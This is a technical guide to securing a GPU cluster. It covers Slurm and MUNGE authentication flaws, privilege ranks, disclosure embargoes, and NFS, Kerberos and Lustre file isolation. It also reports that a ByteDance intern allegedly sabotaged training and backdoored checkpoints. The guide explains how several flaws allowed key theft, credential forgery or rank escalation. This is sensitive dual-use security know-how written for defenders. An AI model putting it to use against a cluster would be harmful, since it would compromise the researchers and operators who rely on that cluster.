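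The cause was a missing length check. A MUNGE message contains several fields of variable size, each preceded by its length. The program reserved memory to match the stated length of every field except the network address, which it copied into a fixed space of 4 bytes. The stated length of the address could be as high as 255, and the program copied that many bytes without checking, overwriting the data that followed. The daemon did not need to accept this kind of message from users. It did reject such messages, but only after unpacking them, as AlmaLinux's *Fix buffer overflow when unpacking message address* explains. The faulty code was about 20 years old.

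An attacker who extracted the key material could forge credentials for any user, including root. Accounts differ on whether anyone had shown this in practice. The advisory in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN149* (2026) describes forgery as straightforward in theory but absent from the demonstration program, whereas the text that AlmaLinux distributes with the fix refers to a program that demonstrates forgery. The difference matters little to an administrator, because stealing the key was the hard part. Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, told sites in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* (2026) to treat the flaw as one that gives local users root access.

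Dunlap knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Its public record, MITRE's *MUNGE has a buffer overflow in message unpacking allows key leakage* (2026), includes an entry from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that also lists no exploitation. But CISA made that entry 17 minutes after the record appeared, so it is weak evidence. Past attacks would be hard to find, since a forged credential passes every check and Slurm's logs would show a job from a legitimate user.

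The fix is to install MUNGE 0.5.18 and restart the daemon on every machine. Slurm needs no change. Red Hat added the fix to older versions, so its repaired package for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, for example, is still numbered 0.5.13. Administrators of Red Hat systems should compare the full package number with Red Hat's advisory, because the version number alone doesn't show whether the fix is installed.

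Container images need a separate check. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25506* (2026) also lists an image that the company supplies for serving models with vLLM, an open-source inference program. It dates the repaired image to 12 May, almost three months after the repaired packages for one release of Red Hat's operating system. An old copy of MUNGE inside an image is harmless if nobody runs the daemon there with the cluster's key, but an administrator who has updated all 67 machines may not know that the copy exists.

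Most sites that described their updates had no trouble. In replies to Wickberg, administrators at the Technical University of Denmark, the Charité hospital in Berlin and a computing centre in Wrocław reported updating MUNGE while jobs ran. But Griebel (2026), in *Restarting slurmd kills still-running jobs*, reported that many node daemons at one site died after the update and that restarting them cancelled users' jobs. Andrus (2026) suspected that someone had changed the key at the same time, and Christopher Samuel, who had updated more than 5,000 nodes without a problem, raised the same possibility. A cautious site can update a few nodes first and watch their jobs.

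### Whether to replace the key

Updating MUNGE stops further thefts through this flaw, but it doesn't invalidate a key that someone has already stolen. Dunlap therefore advised sites to schedule maintenance and generate new keys after patching. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares research computing, passed on the same advice. Wickberg advised sites that patched promptly not to replace the key, because Slurm has no safe way to do it while the cluster is running. Wickberg added that sites with reason to suspect a theft might still want to replace it.

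The procedure in the advisory has four steps:

1. Stop the MUNGE daemon on all machines.
2. Generate a new key on one machine.
3. Copy it securely to all the others.
4. Start the daemon again everywhere.

Replacing the MUNGE key interrupts the cluster because all of its MUNGE daemons must use the same key. If an administrator replaced the key on one machine at a time, machines with the new key would reject credentials from those with the old one. Stopping MUNGE everywhere avoids this, but nothing can authenticate while it is stopped. A running training program may continue to compute, but its script can't start another step, and the node daemon can't report to the controller that the job has finished. Careful administrators therefore let all jobs finish before stopping MUNGE.

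On the example cluster, this waiting wastes more GPU time than the maintenance does. Suppose jobs may run for up to three days, the site stops starting new ones, and the existing ones finish at an even rate. An average of half the 512 GPUs are idle over those 72 hours, a loss of 18,432 GPU-hours. Two hours of maintenance add 1,024. Slurm can recover some of the loss by running short jobs in the gaps.

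Wickberg's advice makes sense for the days after the disclosure, when attackers had just learned of the flaw and prompt patching left them little time. It doesn't protect against anyone who had found the flaw earlier. Lazard found the two-decade-old bug with minutes of fuzzing, so an earlier discovery is quite possible, and MUNGE keys don't expire, so a stolen key would work until the site replaced it. Dunlap's advice is better in the long run, but following it rarely justifies an emergency shutdown. Paul Edmon, an administrator who replied to Wickberg, patched at once and planned to replace the key at the next regular maintenance. That is the best course for most sites, because they have to empty the cluster then anyway.

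RWTH Aachen scheduled maintenance to replace its Munge key and, in *Security Update and Cluster Maintenance for Munge* (2026), asked users to check their job lists for jobs they didn't recognise. If a user finds one that nobody can explain, the site should replace the key immediately instead of waiting for scheduled maintenance, and accept the loss of running jobs.

### Slurm's built-in authentication

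Since version 23.11, Slurm has included its own replacement for MUNGE, auth/slurm. The controller, the node daemons and the accounting service create and check credentials themselves. A login node runs none of these, so it needs a small additional daemon, sackd. Sites that used auth/slurm were not exposed to the MUNGE flaw.

The replacement for MUNGE still depends on one secret key stored on all 67 machines. Someone who steals it can impersonate any of the 300 users, just as with MUNGE. Replacing MUNGE also doesn't fix flaws in Slurm's own daemons, several of which Wickberg listed when announcing Slurm 26.05.4.

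The key is much easier to replace with auth/slurm. Since version 24.05, a site can use a key file, slurm.jwks, that holds several named keys. Each can have an expiry date, and one is the default. An administrator can add a new key next to the old one on all the machines, make the new one the default and have Slurm reread its configuration. During the changeover, every machine can check credentials made with either key. Once no credentials made with the old key are in use, the administrator can delete that key or let it expire. The cluster doesn't have to stop, so the site can replace its key every few months or on the day it suspects a theft.

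Many sites let the controller send its configuration to the other machines, but Slurm deliberately leaves out the key file, so administrators have to deliver it to each node by some other secure means. When Nielsen (2024) raised this problem in *How to get started with auth/slurm?*, Ethan Simmons of SchedMD's support team pointed out that the file is equivalent to a password.

### Signed web tokens

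A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short signed text that contains a user name, a creation time and an expiry time. Slurm accepts these tokens in addition to MUNGE or auth/slurm, mainly for programs that submit jobs through its web interface. According to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, they work only for requests from a client to the controller or the accounting service. The node daemons don't accept them, so a user can't start an interactive job with one. Once a job is in the queue, Slurm uses MUNGE or auth/slurm for all further authentication.

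The node daemons don't check tokens, so they don't need the signing key. On the example cluster, the key is only on the controller, so someone with root on a compute node can't read it. Anyone who has the key can create a token for any user, and SchedMD equates that power with being root on the cluster.

A stolen token does less damage than a stolen key because it identifies only one user and expires after 1,800 seconds by default. Users can create their own tokens, and some will want long-lived ones for scripts. Administrators can set a maximum lifetime or prevent users from creating tokens.

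A site can also let an outside identity service, such as Keycloak, sign the tokens. The service keeps a private key, and the controller needs only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. An intruder who reads the controller's key file therefore can't use it to create tokens. An intruder who adds a key to that file or takes over the identity service can still create tokens for any user. The identity service therefore needs as much protection as the controller, which can be hard to provide because the service may also handle the organisation's e-mail logins.

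| Method | Where the secret key lies | What its theft allows | What expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNGE | All 67 Slurm machines | Impersonating any user to any Slurm daemon | Credentials, typically after 300 seconds; the key never expires |
| auth/slurm | All 67 Slurm machines | Impersonating any user to any Slurm daemon | Keys, if the site gives them expiry dates |
| JWT signed with Slurm's key | The controller | Submitting requests as any user | Tokens, after 1,800 seconds by default; the key never expires |
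| JWT signed by an identity service | The identity service | Submitting requests as any user | Tokens, after a time that the service sets |

### Changing the method

A cluster can use only one main authentication method at a time. Slurm's daemons keep the method they read from the configuration file at startup, whereas a user's command reads the file each time it runs. If an administrator changed the file from MUNGE to auth/slurm on a running cluster, new commands would send auth/slurm credentials to daemons that still accepted only MUNGE. Running job steps would also fail, because they have to communicate with the daemons to finish. SchedMD therefore instructs sites to let all jobs end and stop every Slurm daemon before making the change, which is why Wickberg advised against switching to auth/slurm as a quick response to the MUNGE flaw.

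Adding web tokens is less disruptive because they supplement the main authentication method, MUNGE. Running jobs can keep using MUNGE while the administrator adds the signing key and restarts the controller.

### What to choose

A new cluster should use auth/slurm, with the file for several keys from the first day. Setting this up before any jobs are running avoids interrupting them later, and the file lets the site replace a key without emptying the cluster. MUNGE has a longer history, but a serious flaw went unnoticed for most of it, so that history is not a strong argument for choosing MUNGE. Software distributors are also moving toward auth/slurm. Canonical's *Cryptography and authentication* describes a packaged version of Slurm that uses it, and SchedMD's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* records a change that makes MUNGE optional in Slurm's own packages, though they still install it by default.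 The site should add web tokens only if a portal or an automated service needs them.

An existing cluster that runs MUNGE should patch it immediately and keep using it until the next planned maintenance. Replacing the MUNGE key and switching to auth/slurm both require an empty cluster, so a site that is ready can switch then instead of replacing the key, and avoid emptying the cluster for future key changes. Preparing for the switch is the harder part. Simmons recommended trying it on a completely separate test cluster, which Nielsen's department at the Technical University of Denmark didn't have in December 2024. The department was still running MUNGE 14 months later, when the flaw became public. A few virtual machines are enough to practise the switch and test how the key file reaches each node. A site that hasn't done this by the maintenance date should keep MUNGE, replace its key and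 prepare to switch at the following maintenance.

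## Limiting what jobs and administrators can do in Slurm

After Slurm verifies who sent a request, it must also limit what that person can do. A user's programs may run only under that user's UID, and staff with elevated privileges may change only what their privilege level allows. Slurm's own code enforces both limits, and flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 let people bypass them.

### Where a job launch runs as root

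Slurm can run a site's own scripts before a job (prologs) and after it (epilogs), for example to check the GPUs or delete leftover files. The table shows which account each stage of the researcher's training job runs under. The entries for scripts come from SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*.

| Stage | Machine | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's prolog | Controller | Slurm's service account |
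| Node prolog | Compute nodes | Normally root |
| Preparing the job step | Compute nodes | Root |
| Task prolog and training program | Compute nodes | The researcher |
| Node epilog | Compute nodes | Normally root |
| Controller's epilog | Controller | Slurm's service account |

For each job step, the node daemon starts a step process (slurmstepd), which keeps root privileges until it is ready to start the researcher's program. By then it has already handled data she controls, such as her job's environment variables. A programming error at this stage can give an ordinary user root on the node and, on most clusters, the MUNGE key.

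A site's own scripts carry a similar risk. Slurm passes the job's comment, working directory and output path to the node prolog, and the user chooses all three. In Slurm's source code, SchedMD warns developers to put a safe prefix on the names of variables that users control, because a malicious user could otherwise run any code as root during the prolog or epilog. The prefix doesn't help if a site's script executes the variable's contents, so script authors should treat all such values as untrusted.

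By default, the node prolog runs only when the job's first step starts on that node. A user who logs in to an assigned node without starting a step could therefore work there before the prolog has run, unless the site configures Slurm to run the prolog as soon as the node is assigned. The epilog always runs on every node of the job, so it is the safer place to clear one user's data before the next user arrives.

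### What the signed credential proves

The researcher's own launch command delivers the credential that lists what a job step may use, so the node daemon has to detect forgeries. With MUNGE, the signature is itself a MUNGE credential, which any user can obtain, but only under their own UID. The node daemon therefore checks that the contents are unaltered and that the signer is either root or SlurmUser, the service account that the controller runs under. The code in a set of patches from Debian (2026) shows both checks.

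If the researcher has 2 GPUs on a node and edits her credential to claim all 8, the signature no longer matches. If she signs the edited version herself, the signature carries her UID, 1032, and the node daemon rejects it. But anyone who can run a program as SlurmUser can authorise any step for any user. In a warning about an earlier flaw, OSG (2022) noted that access to this account is enough to run any process as root.

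### Slurm's ranks

SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes three permission levels above the ordinary user. An "account" in Slurm is a project or group that jobs count against, not a login.

| Rank | What the holder may change | How the database stores it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own jobs | Level "None" in the user's record |
| Account coordinator | Users, sub-accounts, limits and jobs within one account, but no limit above that of the parent account | A separate table of coordinators and their accounts |
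| Operator | Every user, account and other record in the database, and reservations of nodes | Level "Operator" in the user's record |
| Administrator | The same records, and anything on the controller | Level "Admin" in the user's record |

Staff change these records with the sacctmgr command, which contacts Slurm's accounting service (slurmdbd). The service looks up the sender's rank, makes the change and logs it. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr* manual, the database can serve several clusters and holds one record for each user name. A user's rank therefore applies on all the clusters. If the example cluster shared its database with a test cluster, a student made an administrator to experiment on the test cluster would also be an administrator of the 64 production nodes.

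Operators and administrators have the same powers in the database and differ only in what they may do on the controller. The boundary between them is fragile because the administrator rank is itself stored in the database.

### From coordinator to administrator

Sites grant the coordinator role freely because it covers only one account. SchedMD's support staff suggested it to a customer in *How to elevate a user for restricted semi-admin permissions* (2023). Brigham Young University makes every faculty member the coordinator of their research group's account, according to its Office of Research Computing's *Slurm Account Coordinator*.

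In 2025, Sekou Diakite of HPE reported that a coordinator could promote a user to administrator. Coordinators may add users to their account, but the accounting service also let them add a user with a higher rank than their own. Wickberg announced the fix on 7 May.

The flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026), scores it at 4.2 out of 10. That seems too low for a site where every professor is a coordinator, since one professor's stolen login could have let an attacker take over the scheduler. The record appeared on 16 January 2026, eight months after the fix, so sites that depend on such records to find outdated software may have missed the flaw until then. The fix prevents new promotions but doesn't reverse old ones, so sites should also check their list of administrators for names they don't recognise.

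### The eight identifiers of September 2026

On 2 September 2026, Wickberg announced Slurm 26.05.4 and patched versions of two older branches. The release covers eight CVEs (publicly catalogued security flaws), seven of which fall into five types.

| Kind | CVE-2026- | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in root processes | 65108, 65138, 65168 | The node daemon or step process trusted the size of data it received |
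| Skipped credential check | 65107 | The node daemon did not verify the signature on some file transfers |
| Unsafe file paths | 65109 | Root followed a path that a user could redirect |
| Unsafe database input | 65139 | Text from requests became part of database commands |
| Operator altering administrators | 65140 | The accounting service did not compare the ranks of the two people |
| None of these | 65165 | A job step's node count could disagree with its list of nodes |

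CVE-2026-65108 is potentially the most damaging on a cluster with many ordinary users. It involves SPANK plug-ins, which add options to Slurm's commands and pass them to the nodes in environment variables. The step process, while still running as root, copied each variable's name into a 1,024-byte buffer without checking the name's length. The other two memory errors could crash the step process or the node daemon, or make the daemon read past the end of a message. MUNGE's February 2026 flaw had much the same cause.

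The skipped check affected sbcast, Slurm's tool for copying a file to all of a job's nodes. Slurm can send a program along with the libraries it needs, but the node daemon verified the signature only for the program. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*, a user could therefore alter the list of groups in the credential and write to places they normally couldn't. On the example cluster, those might have included another team's dataset.

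The omission was probably because one credential covers the program and all its libraries, and MUNGE rejects a credential it has already decoded. The first patch, dated 15 May, avoided this problem by allowing repeated credentials for every file. A second patch, dated 17 August, limited the exception to libraries.

CVE-2026-65109 affects only sites that run containers through Slurm. When a container job ended, root deleted certain files by following a path through directories the user owned. The user could redirect that path to delete files elsewhere, but only files with particular names. SchedMD dealt with worse errors of this kind in 2023, which let a user take ownership of any file on the system.

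The database flaw arose because the accounting service inserted text from requests, such as cluster names, directly into its database commands, so specially chosen text could change what a command did. Slurm now rejects cluster names that contain quotation marks or backslashes, because the usual remedy of neutralising special characters doesn't work for the names of database tables. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-65139* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.1 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker needs only low privileges. The same database stores the ranks, so an attacker who wrote to it could have become an administrator directly.

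CVE-2026-65140 allowed operators to add, remove or rename administrators, and a renamed administrator's record kept its rank. Adding a user who already existed could also overwrite that user's rank. The problem was partly in the design, since SchedMD had documented for years that operators could modify any user. Now only an administrator can add, remove or rename another administrator. Wickberg doesn't explain in the announcement what an attacker could gain from the mismatch between node count and node list.

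### Two weeks' notice for paying customers

SchedMD told its support customers about these flaws on 19 August, two weeks before the public release, and gave them patches on request. This is the normal procedure under SchedMD's *Security Policy*. Customers may share the details only with their operations staff and management, and the fix stays out of the public source code until the embargo ends. SchedMD may tell Linux distributors that a fix is coming, but not what it repairs. Support customers also got two weeks' notice of the coordinator flaw and of the six flaws listed in SchedMD's *Slurm Version 22.05.11, 23.02.07, and 23.11.1 Are Now Available* (2023).

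For a site without a contract, the most dangerous period starts on release day, when anyone can compare the old and new source code to find the flaws. The site is only beginning to plan its update then, while paying customers may already have finished theirs. There may also be no temporary workaround, as with the 2023 flaws, where the only remedy was to patch and restart the affected daemons.

The embargo is still defensible, because announcing the flaws to everyone at once would leave every site unpatched on the day attackers learned of them. But it means sites have to pay for early warning, and a university with hundreds of students on its cluster may need that warning more than a company with one trusted team. Paying customers who had patched in August probably still had to install the public release, because the patches for CVE-2026-65165 are dated 1 and 2 September.

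Some sites get Slurm fixes through a supplier. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) reports that Google fixed the sbcast flaw in its default cluster images on 27 August, six days before the public release. But existing nodes stayed vulnerable until customers recreated them, and Google did not publish the bulletin until 4 September. Images with an older GPU driver get no patch. Debian's fixed package is dated 7 September, and fixes in other distributions can arrive much later.

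A site without a contract should subscribe to Slurm's announcement list, run a version that still receives fixes and be ready to update within days. After updating, it also has to restart the Slurm daemons. Red Hat (2022) warned that systems remained vulnerable to that year's authentication flaw until every daemon had restarted.

### Settings to choose, and how mistakes show

A few Slurm settings limit the damage from flaws that have not yet been patched. Administrators have to search for settings that are too loose because everything keeps working, whereas a setting that is too strict usually breaks something and users complain.

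The controller should run under its own service account, not as root or under an account shared with another service such as monitoring. MUNGE and the database also need separate accounts. If SlurmUser has a different UID on one node, the mistake is soon noticed because that node rejects the controller's credentials and jobs fail to start there. Sharing the account with another service causes no error, but an administrator can detect it by listing every process and scheduled task that runs as SlurmUser and checking for any that aren't part of Slurm.

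Few people need a high rank. On the example cluster, two administrators and two or three operators should be enough, with team leaders as coordinators. An employee may never notice that their rank is too high, whereas a rank that is too low leads to refusals and a request for help. The standard list of users shows each person's level but leaves out coordinators unless the reviewer requests them. The accounting service's log records who changed which record and when.

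Only root should be able to change prologs, epilogs and plug-ins, or the directories that contain them. TensorWave, a GPU cloud company, runs scripts from a customer directory as root on the nodes. This is convenient, but anyone who can write to the directory can become root. Slurm's configuration file needs the same protection because it names the scripts to run. Niflheim's *Slurm configuration* describes a setup in which nodes fetch that file from the controller, so altering the controller's copy would affect all 64 nodes.

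Slurm gives these scripts no search path, so a script that calls a program without its full path may fail. If a node prolog fails, Slurm takes the node out of service and by default puts the job on hold, so a bad update can disable one node after another as jobs arrive. A script that the wrong person can edit still runs normally, so only a check of file ownership and permissions will reveal the problem. Third-party SPANK plug-ins need separate attention because SchedMD's security process doesn't cover them.

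If the accounting service runs on the controller, its database should accept connections only from that machine. Otherwise, someone who has the database password can connect directly and change a rank without any check by Slurm. The accounting service doesn't log such a change, so a rank with no matching log entry is a warning sign. An exposed database causes no symptoms, but an administrator can test for it by trying to connect from a compute node. Users' accounting commands don't need access to the database, but they fail on the login nodes if a firewall also blocks the accounting service. Restricting database connections would not have stopped CVE-2026-65139, because the harmful text arrived through the accounting service.

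## Protecting files on shared storage

The shared filesystem checks permissions for each read and write, usually using a UID that the client machine supplies without proof. Elevated privileges in Slurm do not give a user access to another user's files.

### What an NFS server checks

NFS (Network File System) lets many machines mount directories stored on one server. According to Debian's *exports.man*, the manual for the Linux server's settings, access depends on the user ID (UID) and group ID (GID) in each request, and the default security mode uses no cryptography. When a researcher with UID 1032 opens a file on a compute node, the node's kernel sends that number to the server, which compares it with the file's owner and permissions without requiring a password or signature.

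Two cruder checks limit who can abuse it. The administrator lists the machines that may mount each directory, by name or network address. By default, the server also rejects requests from network ports above 1023. Linux normally reserves the lower ports for root, so an ordinary user can't write a program that impersonates someone else by sending their UID.

Anyone with root on a listed machine can do so. So can anyone who connects their own laptop, on which they have root, to the cluster network and gives it a permitted address. On the example cluster, the 2 login nodes and 64 compute nodes mount the home directories. Listing these machines individually is better than permitting the whole network range, but an intruder could still take over the address of a node that is down for repair.

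The Linux server can shut out the laptop by requiring a certificate from each client, using TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. This doesn't stop an intruder with root on a compute node, because the node has a valid certificate. The server also still accepts clients that don't use TLS unless the administrator makes it compulsory, and even then, one of the stricter settings encrypts the traffic without checking who the client is.

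### What root squash prevents

NFS servers normally apply root squash, which treats requests from root on a client as coming from an unprivileged account, usually user ID 65534. Without it, root on any node could alter every file on the share, including programs that other people run. Linuxtopia's *Do Not Use the no_root_squash Option*, a copy of a Red Hat guide, adds that root squash stops a remote root user from storing programs that run with root's rights. The 2020 backdoor was such a program.

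Root squash does not protect users' own files. An intruder with root on a node can switch to a researcher's UID before opening her directory, and the server treats the request as hers. Red Hat's *File Permissions* warns that root on a client can reach any file on the share this way. Files owned by other powerful accounts are just as exposed, including those in administrators' home directories, so administrators should keep their keys and scripts off the shared filesystem.

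Some sites turn root squash off because they need root to write to the share. Debian's manual describes this as mainly useful for diskless machines, which load their operating system over the network. A site with diskless machines can put the system files on a separate share and keep root squash on for the home directories. Administrators should also check the setting on rented storage. New filesystems in Amazon's managed Lustre service start with root squash disabled, according to AWS's *Lustre root squash*.

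### Kerberos and its price

Kerberos makes users prove their identity instead of just stating a UID. A central server checks the user's password and issues a ticket, an encrypted credential that expires after some hours. The NFS server accepts requests only from someone with a valid ticket, so an attacker can no longer open the researcher's files just by switching to UID 1032 on a node.

An intruder with root can still steal tickets that are on the machine. In its guide *Kerberos, Home Directories, and You*, Simon Fraser University tells users to destroy their tickets before logging out, because anyone with administrator rights could use the ones left behind. But the damage is much smaller. If two people have jobs on a compute node, an intruder with root there can reach only those two people's files, not the files of all 300. A login node exposes more, since dozens of people may have tickets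 on it at once.

NFS supports three Kerberos modes of increasing strength. krb5 verifies who sent each request, krb5i also detects changes to the data in transit, and krb5p adds encryption. Red Hat's *Performance issues on the NFS client* gives speeds from a test that wrote one file of about 50 GB.

| Mode | NFS 4.1 | NFS 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No Kerberos | 871 MB/s | 870 MB/s |
| krb5 | 869 MB/s | 872 MB/s |
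| krb5i | 409 MB/s | 407 MB/s |
| krb5p | 349 MB/s | 262 MB/s |

Proof of identity did not reduce speed in this test, but encryption reduced it by 60% to 70%. Diprose, who managed research computing at an Oxford institute, saw a similar drop, to about a third of the krb5 speed (*nfs krb5p performance*, 2021).

Sources disagree on how much krb5 alone slows NFS. Wang (2023), in *question about the performance impact of sec=krb5*, quoted figures from Microsoft that put the loss of throughput at 53%. Charles Hedrick found that implausible. In a single run on a busy server, he unpacked 80,000 files in 98 seconds with krb5 and 89 seconds without it. The number of connections may explain part of the disagreement. When the client in Red Hat's case used four connections at once, throughput rose to 1.1 GB/s for unprotected NFS but fell to 323 MB/s with krb5, according to the Japanese version of Red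 Hat's page. GPU clusters often rely on parallel connections to keep up with training, so a site should measure krb5 with its own settings before adopting it.

### Tickets that expire before the job does

Kerberos tickets suit people who can enter a password every day. TU Delft's *Kerberos* lists a maximum ticket lifetime of 10 hours on the university's systems, with renewal for up to 7 days. After that, the user must enter the password again to get a new ticket.

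Slurm jobs often start when their owner is asleep, so Slurm at Delft uses an add-on called AUKS to cache a copy of the user's ticket and runs the job with it. The user still has to refresh the cached copy while the job waits and runs. Suppose a researcher obtains a ticket when she submits a three-day job on 32 GPUs, and the job waits five days in the queue. Even if she always renews the ticket on time, it reaches its 7-day limit when the job has a day left to run. Kerberos doesn't end the program, but the program then gets "Permission denied" whenever it opens a file. If it ignores the error and keeps computing, it can waste 768 GPU-hours on results it cannot save.

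Delft's alternative is a keytab, a file of key material that can fetch new tickets without a password. It works until the user changes the password, which Delft requires at least every six months. PSI, a Swiss research institute, has users keep a keytab in their own directory so that jobs can open private storage. A keytab solves the problem of expiring tickets, but it is itself a long-lived secret. Anyone who obtains the file can access everything the user has, according to Simon Fraser's guide.

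That university decided against Kerberos on its cluster, where jobs may run for weeks or months. It uses Kerberos on desktop workstations because many professors insist on administrator rights there. Its locked-up servers, which only trusted staff administer, use plain NFS. This division is reasonable as long as nobody breaks into the servers, but the 2020 intruders gained root on machines of this kind.

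Some sites run Slurm on storage that accepts only Kerberos. In a reply to *Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI* (Burian, 2025), an administrator named William described a working cluster with "quite a few moving parts". It uses krb5i on most shares and krb5p on very few, because krb5p is slower. Users can't log in with SSH keys, because the login node needs their password to get a ticket. The one-day SSH certificates recommended for the example cluster wouldn't give the login node a password either, so users would have to type one for the storage after logging in.

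NVIDIA has published a newer tool for passing tickets to jobs, which its engineers presented at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source conference, as an improvement on AUKS. According to NVIDIA's *Sybil*, a central service stores and renews the tickets, and a plug-in fetches them for each job. The sample configuration allows any registered machine in a given address range to fetch users' tickets. If a site copies it unchanged, someone with root on one compute node can get other users' tickets, so the site is placing much the same trust in its machines that Kerberos was meant to remove.

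### Dividing machines into groups

Lustre, a filesystem that spreads data over many servers for speed, has a feature called nodemap that can limit which user identities each group of machines can use. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) explains that Lustre assigns a client to a group by its network address and translates the client's UIDs into the numbers it stores. It can also confine the group to one directory. *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (The Lustre Collective, 2026) gives an example where Lustre adds 100,000 to every UID from the first tenant and 200,000 to every UID from the second. A file created by UID 1032 then belongs to 101,032 if the user is from the first tenant and 201,032 if the user is from the second. Root on the first tenant's machines can impersonate any of that tenant's users but can't produce a number that belongs to the second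 tenant.

*Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef, 2025) lists a "trusted" nodemap property that leaves client UIDs unchanged and an "admin" property that lets root remain root. Lustre's own servers need both. Clients that match no group fall into a default group, which administrators cannot remove, according to Buisson's 2024 talk, also titled *Lustre Nodemap Update*. Administrators should set this group to refuse all access.

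A client's address doesn't reliably show which group it belongs to, because someone with root on the client can change it. Buisson's remedy is to give each group a secret key, so that a machine using another client's address fails the check. In September 2025 he was working on a version that identifies clients by key alone. The Lustre Collective still listed strong tenant authentication as a gap in 2026.

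Nodemap would do little to separate the example cluster's teams from one another. Any team's job may run on any of the 64 compute nodes, so all the nodes have to be in one group. Nodemap would work well for separating the Slurm cluster from the 16 Kubernetes machines.

NFS can achieve something similar with a separate share for each project, mounted only on that project's machines. Each share should be its own filesystem. If the administrator shares only a subdirectory, a malicious client may reach files outside it by guessing NFS file identifiers. The server has an option to check for this, but it can cause problems when someone renames a file that is in use. Separate filesystems divide the capacity in advance, however, so one project can run out of space while another has plenty.

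Encrypting the file server's disks protects the data if the disks are stolen, but the server still decrypts files for any client whose request it accepts. If users encrypt files before storing them, an intruder with a forged UID gets only unreadable data. However, the users' jobs then need the key, and anyone with root access to the node where a job runs can read it from memory.

| Remedy | What root on one compute node can still read | What an unapproved machine can read | Main cost |
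|---|---|---|---|
| Root squash | Files of all 300 users | The same, if it has a permitted address | Administrators can't work on the share as root |
| Client certificates | Files of all 300 users | Nothing | A certificate on every machine |
| Kerberos | Files of users with tickets on that node | Nothing without a stolen ticket | Renewing tickets; lower speed with krb5i or krb5p |
| Lustre nodemap with keys | Files of that machine's group | Nothing without the group's key | Separate machines for each group |
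| Separate filesystem per project | Projects mounted on that node | Projects that permit its address | Divided capacity and less flexible scheduling |
| Encryption by the user | Files whose keys are in use on that node | Only encrypted data | Handling keys in every job |

For the example cluster, certificates and root squash are the right minimum, since neither affects how jobs run. Kerberos is worth the trouble for a project with confidential data and short jobs. If it were required for everyone, all 300 users would probably end up storing keytabs in their home directories.

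### What one user can do to another

An attacker can do much damage without root access. Linux commonly makes new files readable by everyone. If the home directory is also open, all 300 users can read an access token stored there for a model repository or a cloud account, and any private SSH keys whose owner has loosened their permissions.

Write access is more dangerous than read access because it lets one user run code as another. A team may keep one Python environment in a shared directory where every member can install packages. Anyone who alters a package there can run code under the UID of each colleague who uses the environment. Login scripts carry the same risk if a group can write to the user's home directory.

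Checkpoints can also carry code that runs when a program loads them. Many use pickle, a Python format that allows this unless the program restricts what it accepts. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) advises using safetensors, which holds only the numbers, and scanning any pickle files a team can't avoid. Safetensors prevents hidden code from running, but it does not reveal whether someone has changed the weights.

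In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It denied rumours that the interference had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars (TechNode, 2024). In November it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports the allegation that the intern tampered with code in June and July out of frustration over how the company allocated resources.

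Other details are less certain. People Matters, a publication on personnel management, cites media reports that the intern altered colleagues' model weights and used an unsafe file format to plant a backdoor in checkpoints. He also allegedly inserted random delays and attended the team's debugging meetings. The company says he repeatedly denied wrongdoing. If the reports are right, most of this required only permission to change files that other people's jobs would load. Random delays and worse results look like ordinary bugs, so a team may spend weeks debugging before it suspects a person.

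### The file rules at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Linux lets a file's owner decide who may use it. Prout and colleagues restrict this so that users can share files only through a group the centre has approved.

Each user's default group is private and contains only that user. Root owns every home directory, and users access their own through their private group, so they cannot open it to others. People who want to share files request a project group. Each project group has one or more data stewards, usually the project's leaders, who approve members and are responsible for the files the group stores.

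The centre enforces this with changes to the Linux kernel. Linux normally has a umask, a list of permissions to withhold from new files, but users can change or override it for any file. The centre's version, called smask, removes all access for people outside the file's group, and the kernel applies it even when the owner explicitly grants such access. Finer-grained access lists can name only groups the user belongs to. The team also contributed a patch to Lustre so that it respects smask.

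Support staff sometimes need to share a dataset, model or program with everyone. A tool called smask_relax gives them a session in which they can grant everyone permission to read or run a file, but not to change it.

Users can still see the names of one another's files in shared temporary directories, though not the contents. They can also still exchange data through one type of connection between programs on the same machine and through direct use of the fast InfiniBand network. The rules don't stop members of the same project from damaging one another's files. And because each client's kernel applies the mask, a machine without the patch could set permissions that patched machines would block.

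Prout and colleagues report that accidental leaks are greatly reduced but give no before-and-after counts. They say some users find the approved groups bureaucratic, and they use the complaints to teach people about data licences and legal duties. A centre with sensitive data should accept that inconvenience. Maintaining a modified kernel is a larger commitment, but a site that can't manage it can still adopt private groups, root-owned home directories and stewards, which need only ordinary Linux settings.

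### Storage mounted into pods

A pod's specification can set the UID its program runs under, and Kubernetes doesn't check whether that UID belongs to someone on another system. If the 16 Kubernetes machines mount the researchers' filesystem and a container runs as UID 1032, the file server treats the program as the researcher with that UID. The program doesn't have to escape its container or become root. The match can be accidental, because software vendors choose UIDs for their images without knowing who has them at a given site.

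A pod can access only the directories that Kubernetes mounts into it, which limits exposure. But the Lustre Collective warns that when a storage driver gives each tenant's containers their own directory, isolation depends entirely on the security of Kubernetes and the containers. Nodemap can't separate two teams whose pods share a machine, because it assigns each machine to only one tenant. Identification by key should eventually let one machine mount several tenants' directories.

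The file server can remove the problem for model serving. NFS has an option that treats every request from a given machine as coming from one chosen account, whatever UID the client sends. The administrator can apply it to the 16 machines, choose an account that can read only finished checkpoints, and make the share read-only. Lustre can do much the same, and Lustre Wiki's *UID/GID Mapping* describes how to restrict a group of clients to one subdirectory. However, the server can then no longer tell the pods apart, so pods that need to write results should have separate storage.

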